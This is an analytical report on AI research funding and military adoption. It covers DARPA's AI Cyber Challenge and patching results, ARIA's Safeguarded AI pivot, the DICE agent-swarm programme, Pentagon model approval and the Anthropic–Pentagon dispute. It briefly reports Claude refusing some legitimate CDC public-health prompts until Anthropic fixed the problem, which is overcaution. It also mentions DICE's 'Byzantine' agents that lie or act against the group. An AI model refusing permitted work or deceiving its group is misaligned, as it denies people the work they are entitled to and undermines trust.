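The scores are a poor guide to which team had the best AI, because reliability explains most of the gap between the winner, Team Atlanta, with 393 points, and the rest. Two strong systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one Wireshark task filled about a terabyte of disk space. Another ran out of memory on its main machine and never recovered. A fourth lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

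To get round this, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler tools on the same flaws. They began with fuzzing, an established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing without any AI found 34 of the 63 flaws, made up of 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably because of the language models. Triggering many of these flaws required an input that had a complicated format or met a logical condition, and random changes rarely produce such inputs. A language model can infer from the code what the input should look like. Teams that combined basic fuzzing with a language model found several such flaws, whereas the two teams that used a more advanced form of targeted fuzzing found no extra ones with it.

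A later experiment on patching makes it easier to separate the model's contribution from the team's. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the input that triggered each crash and asked for a fix. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the competitors could also have used. In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, repeated the test with ten combinations of newer models and agents, and reported the results in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026).

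| System | Flaws correctly patched, of 63 | Had to find the flaw first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a model from early 2025 | 33 | No |
| All seven finalists together, August 2025 | 43 | Yes |
| Weakest ready-made set-up, February 2026 | about 36 | No |
| Best ready-made set-up, February 2026 | about 45 | No |

About a year of progress in general-purpose tools added 12 correct patches. Most of the gain seems to come from the models, since changing the model affected the results more than changing the agent software around it. Half a year after the final, one ready-made agent repaired slightly more of the flaws than seven specialised systems had together, although it had the great advantage of knowing where to start. Each combination of model and agent software ran only once, so small differences mean little.

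Patch quality changed in a similar way. In 2025, 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others broke a normal function of the program. The most accurate high-scoring competition systems had error rates of 16% to 21%, because they tested patches against many proofs or kept attacking the patched program. By February 2026, the best ready-made agent's error rate had fallen to about 20% without these extra checks.

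Good engineering still helps. While working on the semifinal, Team Atlanta ran a patching agent 20 times on a flaw in the web server nginx, and only five of its patches compiled. When the team supplied two definitions the model had lacked, 18 did. *Prism* (2026), a purpose-built patching system, repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the competition, a success rate at least 27 percentage points higher than those of the tools its developers compared it with. Team Atlanta concluded from the final that traditional program analysis remained essential alongside AI.

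The proper way to measure each technique's contribution would be to move all the teams' techniques onto one platform and remove them one at a time, but nobody has done this yet. Several of Zhang's co-authors belonged to the winning team. But Zhang and co-authors found that a system that reliably applied the simple techniques would have finished in the top three, a result unflattering to the finalists.

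### What became of the tools

All seven finalists in DARPA's competition had to publish their systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half a year later the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and the competition's cloud had closed. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, which made it hard to combine one team's bug finder with another's patcher.

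DARPA planned well for changes in AI. Competitors could switch models fairly easily, and five of the seven teams used the same ready-made gateway to reach different companies' models. DARPA planned less well for the end of the competition, because the design tied teams to a temporary cloud.

"Largely unusable" may be slightly too strong. Four teams had released a version or instructions for running their systems locally, and Chin and colleagues were promoting their own framework as the remedy. They used it to run the winning system on eight projects without the competition cloud and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has since accepted the framework as an early-stage project.

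DARPA also paid the finalists to keep going, setting aside $1.4 million for work on important software, with up to $200,000 for each team. It tracked how the teams dealt with the software's maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A month later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of flaws.

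A commercial model soon overtook the programme at finding bugs, but DARPA's emphasis on repair has stayed relevant for longer. The curl project closed its bug bounty scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google was sending them valid bugs without fixes. Better bug-finding tools add to maintainers' workload, which makes a reliable patching tool more useful.

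### How ARIA stopped part of a programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a civilian body modelled partly on DARPA, has been unusually frank about stopping work that companies were about to overtake. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops ways to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely. One part of the programme builds tools for writing and checking these proofs. Another was going to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI that could use those tools.

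In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for that team shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern over the last four or five models. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for.

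Dalrymple had already concluded that he would probably choose no winner, but he had not thought of stopping the process. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. The decision was quick because the three of them had the authority to make it and were willing to use it. The applicants had presumably spent weeks on their bids and may have been unhappy with the decision.

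ARIA then widened the part of the programme that makes the tools. The tools had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but were now also meant to help people verify software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security. He also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models, since software that checks proofs is hard for a model to fool.

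A specialised AI loses its value when general models can do the same work, but a good proof checker becomes more useful as those models write more proofs. This difference is a better reason for the change than Dalrymple's forecast alone. The new direction still faces competition, including from Anthropic's work on verified code. ARIA has named Fisher as its next chief executive, so she will have to deal with that competition.

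DARPA's expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics) programme faces a similar problem. DARPA launched it in 2025 to speed up pure mathematics with an AI "co-author" that would break hard problems into smaller steps and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and language that a computer can check. General models are now so good at mathematics that, under Fisher's rule, DARPA should no longer pay teams to build a rival prover. It could better justify funding work on whether a machine-made proof is worth having and whether human mathematicians can understand and build on it, since both problems grow as machines produce more proofs.

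### DICE, a three-year bet

In June 2026, while AI Forge was adopting six-month cycles, DARPA opened a 36-month programme on groups of AI agents. Today one central program or agent usually assigns the others' tasks. If an enemy destroys or takes over that coordinator, the whole group can fail. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) asks for agents that organise themselves and still follow their commander's intent.

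One method that DARPA suggests works like an auction. An agent that receives a mission offers to do the part that suits it and passes on the rest. Other agents bid for what remains until every task is assigned. If one agent fails, the group auctions only that agent's task instead of replanning the whole mission.

*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026) sets provisional targets for each phase. "Byzantine" failures, in which an agent may lie or act against the group, are harder to handle than failures in which an agent stops working.

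| | Phase 1, 9 months | Phase 2, 15 months | Phase 3, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages between agents | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Failures the group must survive | 20%, harmless | 20%, Byzantine | 33% |
| Growth of recovery effort with n agents | n² | n log n | n |
| Steps an agent must stay in its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

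The fourth row shows why DARPA thinks this needs new theory. If each of 100,000 agents had to contact every other agent after a failure, they would exchange about 10 billion messages. A few hundred thousand might be enough if the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

DARPA argues that larger models alone will not remove these difficulties. A larger model could still lose its radio link or be the single point that an enemy attacks. This part of the argument is convincing because it doesn't depend on how capable the agents are.

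Other parts are weaker. The call for proposals also cites current models' trouble with long inputs and their tendency to invent missing information, which companies are trying hard to fix. In 2024 DARPA made a similar argument about planning and reasoning, which soon became outdated as models improved. Some of the evidence is also old. To show the value of agent teams, a slide from May 2026 cites a result in which a team beat a single agent running GPT-4, a model from 2023.

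Jha also cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that a group without outside control drifts from its purpose. But the same slide lists 54.8% of the active agents as influenced by humans and only 15.3% as autonomous. The data are weak evidence of how a military group, with a shared mission and no outsiders, would behave.

One important part of DICE's design protects the programme against new models. The teams will build an adaptor that attaches to each agent and must work with models from different companies. If a model's weights are available, the adaptor may read and adjust the model's internal activity. With a closed model, it can work only through such things as the agent's memory and the information the agent receives. DARPA could therefore replace every model in the programme and keep the adaptor.

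The timetable also lets DARPA drop weak approaches. In the first phase, teams compete in four play-offs against the best centrally directed systems, and DARPA uses the results to decide who continues. In the later phases, the teams mainly compete with one another. This is a weakness because a team could win every round while a commercial system outside the programme overtook them all. Including an up-to-date commercial system in every round would give DARPA an early warning if it should stop the programme.

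A long programme still makes sense if better models would make its result more useful and the problem would remain even with a perfect model. DICE meets these conditions for broken links and captured agents. It is less certain to meet them for agents that forget their role, because the next few models might largely fix that problem.

### Do short programmes favour small ideas?

Researchers who expect a review in nine months have a good reason to choose something that will work by then. The AI Cyber Challenge gives this objection some support. It tested whether teams could find a broad range of software flaws more than whether they could find exceptionally difficult ones, and it rewarded dependable engineering more than new ideas. Teams also had little incentive to adapt open models, which are cheaper and easier to inspect, because using AI companies' best models was safer, and only one team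 entered a model it had adapted itself.

DARPA argued in 2023 that a small programme can test a very bold hypothesis. One official conceded that greater risk "sounds odd" alongside the new approach, but said the agency wanted to take that risk in choosing the idea. This is reasonable for an idea that can be tested quickly and decisively, but it doesn't help with one that takes five years to prove or disprove.

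*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and lets people change direction, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, though some of the difference may come from how carefully it selects them. The finding may also apply less to AI, which moves faster than biology and where a patient funder is more likely to find that a company has already finished the work.

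Studies of funders more like DARPA suggest that flexibility need not make them timid. At ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, programme directors have wide discretion over what to fund. Goldstein and Kearney's *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* found that these directors tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. This shows a preference for risky ideas when choosing projects, but not that those ideas succeeded.

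The Air Force tried a different kind of flexibility. Its research contracts for small firms used to specify narrow topics, but in 2018 it began letting firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force could use. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) compared firms that narrowly won contracts with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open contract made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to win military work outside the small-business scheme, while winning a conventional contract had no measurable effect on either. The comparison is strong, but investment and later contracts are only rough signs of useful technology, and the firms were doing short projects, not basic research.

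None of these studies tested what happens when a funder stops a project because a company has overtaken it. They do suggest that DARPA should treat that reason for stopping separately from disappointing early results. A team struggling with a hard problem nobody else has solved may need more time, but if users can already buy something better, a team should stop even when it is meeting all its targets.

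## Getting commercial models into military use

DARPA designed DICE so that its teams can replace one company's model with another's. A military unit benefits from the change only if the Pentagon has bought the new model and approved it for the unit's network. Approval has often taken so long that the model was no longer current. Microsoft reportedly spent 18 months getting OpenAI's GPT-4 onto a top-secret cloud, finishing in 2024. In January 2026 the Pentagon set itself a target of 30 days.

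### From contract to classified network

The route from commercial model to military use is best documented for Claude, because its maker, Anthropic, took the Pentagon to court. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes most of the stages. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025.

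| Stage | What happens | Time in a known case |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the company | Investigators vet the company before it can support secret projects | 18 months for Anthropic |
| Agreeing terms | The two sides settle price, support and permitted uses | Months of talks with Anthropic in 2025–26, without a deal |
| Authorising the service | Officials check the cloud service against the standard for each level of data | Claude passed for unclassified work in June 2025 |
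| Testing the model | Cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluations | Months for ChatGPT |
| Updating | A new model replaces the old one, after more testing | The target is 30 days |

The vetting of Anthropic cleared the company to work on secret projects but did not put a model on any network. It happened to take as long as GPT-4 reportedly took to get onto one.

In 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years. The May 2026 agreements were with eight companies and left out Anthropic. Outsiders learn little about such terms unless they sue. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept sued to get records of the CDAO's dealings with the first four companies.

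A contract for a model doesn't make it available on every military network. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, and Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data. Secret work runs on a separate network called SIPR, and top-secret work on another called JWICS. A model that office staff use every day may therefore be unavailable on the computers officers use to plan operations.

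Testing has to be repeated for every new model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than send out a patch as a software company would. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then give the new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with human and model baselines. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

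Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. If approval takes one month, military users have the newest version two-thirds of the time. If it takes nine months, they are always three models behind, and if it takes 18 months, they are always six behind.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since late 2025, set out its AI strategy on 9 January in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. He called this "AI model parity" and made it a primary criterion for buying models, so a company that can't deliver updates quickly should be at a disadvantage.

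The government also causes some of the delay, so Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The "blockers" he wanted to eliminate include problems with contracting, hiring, data sharing, security authorisations, and test and evaluation. He also wanted offices to accept each other's security authorisations quickly, which would avoid repeated work.

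The CDAO has to measure how fast its seven "pace-setting projects" deploy AI and report the results to the deputy secretary every month. It ranks other AI projects by speed and impact. Most decisions about which projects keep their funding are supposed to be based on how much the projects are used and how they affect missions.

Hegseth justified the hurry by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. It applies the same judgement to a chatbot that helps with travel forms, where it is easy to defend, and to AI agents used in attacks. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, covers agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it. An agent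 that misinterprets its instructions during those steps could kill the wrong people.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Suppliers could then no longer use their own policies to forbid lawful uses.

### GenAI.mil and the 30-day target

GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, is a website where more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, they mostly had "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places. Commercial models made the laboratory's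 chatbots largely unnecessary.

The number of GenAI.mil users grew quickly at first, reaching 1.5 million by 20 June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) and almost 1.7 million by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Mazol also put it at 1.7 million in September, or 57% of the workforce, and thought about half a million of them used GenAI.mil nearly every day.

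That same week an official claimed that the site had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the site, so perhaps the officials count users differently, or Mazol was repeating the July figure. Either way, the figures measure how many people have tried the site, not how much it helps them. If usage decides which projects keep their funding, managers also have a reason to encourage people to log in whether or not doing so helps.

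ChatGPT's rollout is the best public evidence on the 30-day target. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, almost nine months after the launch (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing.

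Bringing in a new supplier thus took far longer than 30 days, even for unclassified work. But the Pentagon's target is for new models, and these could arrive much faster once a company's service is on the platform, so the delay doesn't quite show that the Pentagon is missing its target. The CDAO's speed measurements should show whether later models do arrive faster, but they go to the deputy secretary and the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

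Classified networks are further behind. The January strategy promised models "at all classification levels", but in September Mazol still described extending frontier models to SIPR, JWICS and the most restricted programmes as a plan.

Computing power may also limit how far the Pentagon can take parity. "We don't have the capacity," its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the same conference. He wanted models of the right size for each job, to reduce running costs. Using the newest model for simple tasks such as filling in forms is often expensive, and giving it to everyone could use up computing power needed for harder work.

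### What NSPM-11 added

In June 2026 NSPM-11 extended some of these ideas to all national security agencies. The White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update how they buy AI (section 4(a)). Under the new procedures, they must bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, so that national security staff have what the public has. In the memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

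Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. No one may materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. This also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

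Section 4(a) depends on having many suppliers, but section 3(b) gives agencies a reason to remove one. The Pentagon was already trying to remove Anthropic when Trump signed the memorandum.

### The dispute with Anthropic

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had used Claude under both restrictions, and Lin found that it had not treated them as a security risk.

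In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

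Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026).

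On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice later that day. The talks failed, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon mainly argues that a company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memorandum, Michael added that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon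 that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had misused powers meant for use against saboteurs. It also gave evidence that it couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

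The courts disagreed. Judge Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

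The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, a 2018 act on supply chain security, and in April refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It thought the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's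 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

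Reliability is the Pentagon's better argument. A commander who plans around a model needs to know that the supplier won't dispute a lawful order. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, while accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The sabotage argument is much weaker, because the government gave up most of it in court and the Pentagon's own NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos by April. But a worry about reliability is mainly a reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and it doesn't explain why a company that makes army boots should be unable to use Claude for its accounts.

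### Depending on a few suppliers

Anthropic couldn't switch off a Claude model that the Pentagon had already deployed, but it didn't have to supply the next one. Section 2(c) protects the model already installed, and a fixed copy running on government computers largely satisfies it. But if the military is used to getting a better model every few months, a supplier's refusal will affect it quickly. The Pentagon therefore depends more on companies continuing to deliver as it gets closer to parity.

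Leaving a supplier takes time too. In mid-September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That is about seven months after Trump's order, which allowed six, although the lawsuits may have slowed the work. Adding ChatGPT to an unclassified site took even longer. An agency that loses a supplier in a crisis should therefore expect replacing it to take months, unless a second model is already running on the same network.

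AI companies also depend on the government, which can put far more pressure on them than the size of its own purchases would suggest. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company said in court evidence that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that potential loss would come from losing other customers, including defence contractors.

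Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other companies agree, some may avoid military work, leaving the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. The largest companies have shown little sign of this so far. Google, OpenAI and xAI all have models on GenAI.mil, presumably on terms that allow any lawful use.

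### What this means for research agencies

Hegseth's order to contractors would have affected many of DARPA's research teams. A small firm with one DARPA contract would have had to stop using Claude even for unrelated commercial projects. Lin's ruling removed that threat, but the appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its information systems, including where contractors do the integration. The technology industry group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. A research team now has to work out whether its computers count as Pentagon information systems.

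Losing a supplier can also make research less informative. If DARPA ran another AI Cyber Challenge without Anthropic's models, it would learn less about what the best available AI can do. An adversary who steals or rents a model isn't limited to the Pentagon's approved suppliers.

The waivers in NSPM-11 can cover tests and evaluations, so an agency could still examine a model from a company whose contracts it has ended. But they last a year at most, and DICE is due to run for three years. A program manager who built a project around one company's model would need a new waiver each year, and a plan in case it wasn't granted.

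DARPA is poorly placed to make its own arrangements because it answers to Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it. Its best protection is to design programmes that can switch models, as DICE can. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable but offer another fallback, since a supplier can't take back a copy the agency has downloaded. NSPM-11 explicitly allows agencies to adapt open-source AI, and to develop their own where commercial products are unsuitable.

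### Criticisms of the faster approach

A 30-day target clearly puts testing at risk. If three suppliers each released four models a year, and the Pentagon wanted every one on its unclassified, secret, top-secret and most restricted networks, its staff would have to make 48 approvals a year, almost one a week. Critics are more suspicious because the January strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible blockers, and the board can waive some of the rules in these areas.

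NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing, and officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for it. The Pentagon also spent months on ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the testing, but the Pentagon probably can't test rigorously and meet the target unless it hires many more testers, automates much of the work or starts earlier. If its testers could use the early access that companies may give the government under Executive Order 14409, they would gain up to 30 days, but only for models the order covers.

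Military versions of commercial models also have weaker safeguards. The ordinary Claude service can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Some of this is justified because people who defend against diseases or cyberattacks have to ask questions that would look alarming from anyone else. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But if the supplier can't see misuse, the Pentagon has to look for it, so it matters whether anyone there reads the risk scores.

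According to Graham, Stanley responds to people who want AI development to slow down by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants the United States to stop while China continues, but it doesn't address the concerns of a critic who would accept a new model after 90 days of testing instead of 30.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with its view of imperfect alignment. In January Hegseth considered the risk of imperfect alignment smaller than the risk of moving slowly. In March Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and might contain hidden biases. The Associated Press reported that government lawyers at a July hearing called models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them like hardware. If that is true of Claude, it is also true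 of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Trusting a supplier might rule out deliberate sabotage, but not flaws the supplier hasn't noticed.

An official told Vincent that the Pentagon would keep building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". The January strategy requires systems with standard connections, so that another company can replace a part without help from the main contractor. Having three suppliers on GenAI.mil is also safer than having one.

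But for almost nine months the site offered only Gemini, and by April its users had built 100,000 agents to help with their work, presumably using Google's tools. Anyone moving an agent to ChatGPT would at least have to check that it still does its job, and the people who built it may have changed posts by then. The more staff rely on these agents, the harder it will be to drop Google, even if the underlying software allows it.

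## How other countries' defence research bodies respond

Since the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, an ally that relies on an American model has had to worry about the US government's decisions as well as the developer's. Britain has dealt with this mainly by testing American models early, and France by signing up a French supplier. NATO pools its members' forecasts. China has strong AI companies, but many of their models were trained on chips designed in the United States.

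### Britain tests models it does not own

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) carries out research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, but a civilian body, AISI, does most of the published testing of new models. AISI is part of the science department, DSIT, which said in a ministerial letter that AISI staff work closely with Dstl to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that AISI would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Dstl is a partner in that laboratory, which started with £8.22 million of public money, according to Defence Online.

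AISI revises its findings often. It published two evaluations of new models' hacking ability within about a month in spring 2026. Its first public summary of trends, described in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), drew on tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, or more than one a month.

All this depends on the companies' goodwill. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI and CAISI access to models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July 2026, a month after the American export controls, so it either kept its access or soon regained it. But AISI's permission to test a model doesn't give the British armed forces the right to use it.

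Open-weight models are the obvious fallback. AISI found that on hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That gap may matter less than slow approval. Microsoft reportedly needed 18 months to get GPT-4 onto a top-secret American cloud, so a ministry that could install an open model in one month would still be closer to the frontier. AISI's comparison only covers hacking, though. Both open models are also Chinese, and a British ministry might well accept a weaker model from another country instead.

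The government has begun to pay for this kind of flexibility. On 2 December 2026 it named the first two winners of a scheme to buy from British AI firms, in Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The contracts are small parts of a £180 million programme, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026):

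- Arondite gets £3.1 million for "Sovereign Harness", which should let the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without changing the systems underneath.
- Doubleword gets £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months.

Arondite's project has the same purpose as the adaptor in DARPA's DICE programme, but neither has been proved in service. Being able to switch models easily also helps only if an acceptable second model exists.

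Britain cannot spend enough to reach the AI frontier. *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget included £700 million of AI investment to strengthen cyber security and sovereignty. The five biggest American spenders together spend more than that in a day. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but an American company owns it.

Dstl works with partners when choosing research. It funds academic projects together with EPSRC, the public body that pays for engineering research. Defence Online (2026) expects the Ministry of Defence to favour systems that work smoothly with human decision-makers. It also reports that Dstl is using equipment and methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme to study when military medics would let an AI system decide which casualties to treat first. This is a good choice under Fisher's rule, because even if OpenAI released a better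 model, the army would still not know when its medics are right to trust one.

Britain also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs in August 2026, under an agreement announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). The agreement offers the experience of an army at war, which an American AI company could not easily provide, but there are no results on the public record so far.

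The British record is weakest on what happens after testing. The ministry has a Defence AI Centre to spread the use of AI through the armed forces, but the ministry does not appear to have published which frontier models the forces use or how long approval takes. Saran (2026), in *AI Summit London*, contrasts the speed of AI innovation with the slower pace of military innovation.

### France and its national supplier

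France gives one agency, AMIAD, most of the work that the United States divides among DARPA, the CDAO and others. AMIAD supervises every AI project in the defence ministry, and also builds systems and deploys them on a large scale. *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, by AASSDN, an association of former intelligence staff, describes it as a "digital arsenal". AMIAD's main sites are at Bruz, in Brittany, and Palaiseau, near Paris.

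In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, an engineering school, and a programme on robots that move in packs. At the same event AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains large language models. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The nine months between the memorandum and the agreement are about as long as the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil.

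*France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) reported that the agreement lets the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service use Mistral's models alongside the armed forces. The models will run on France's own infrastructure, which should prevent a foreign government from cutting off a model already in use. Mistral is also subject to French law as a French company, so the French government has far more influence over it than it would have over Anthropic.

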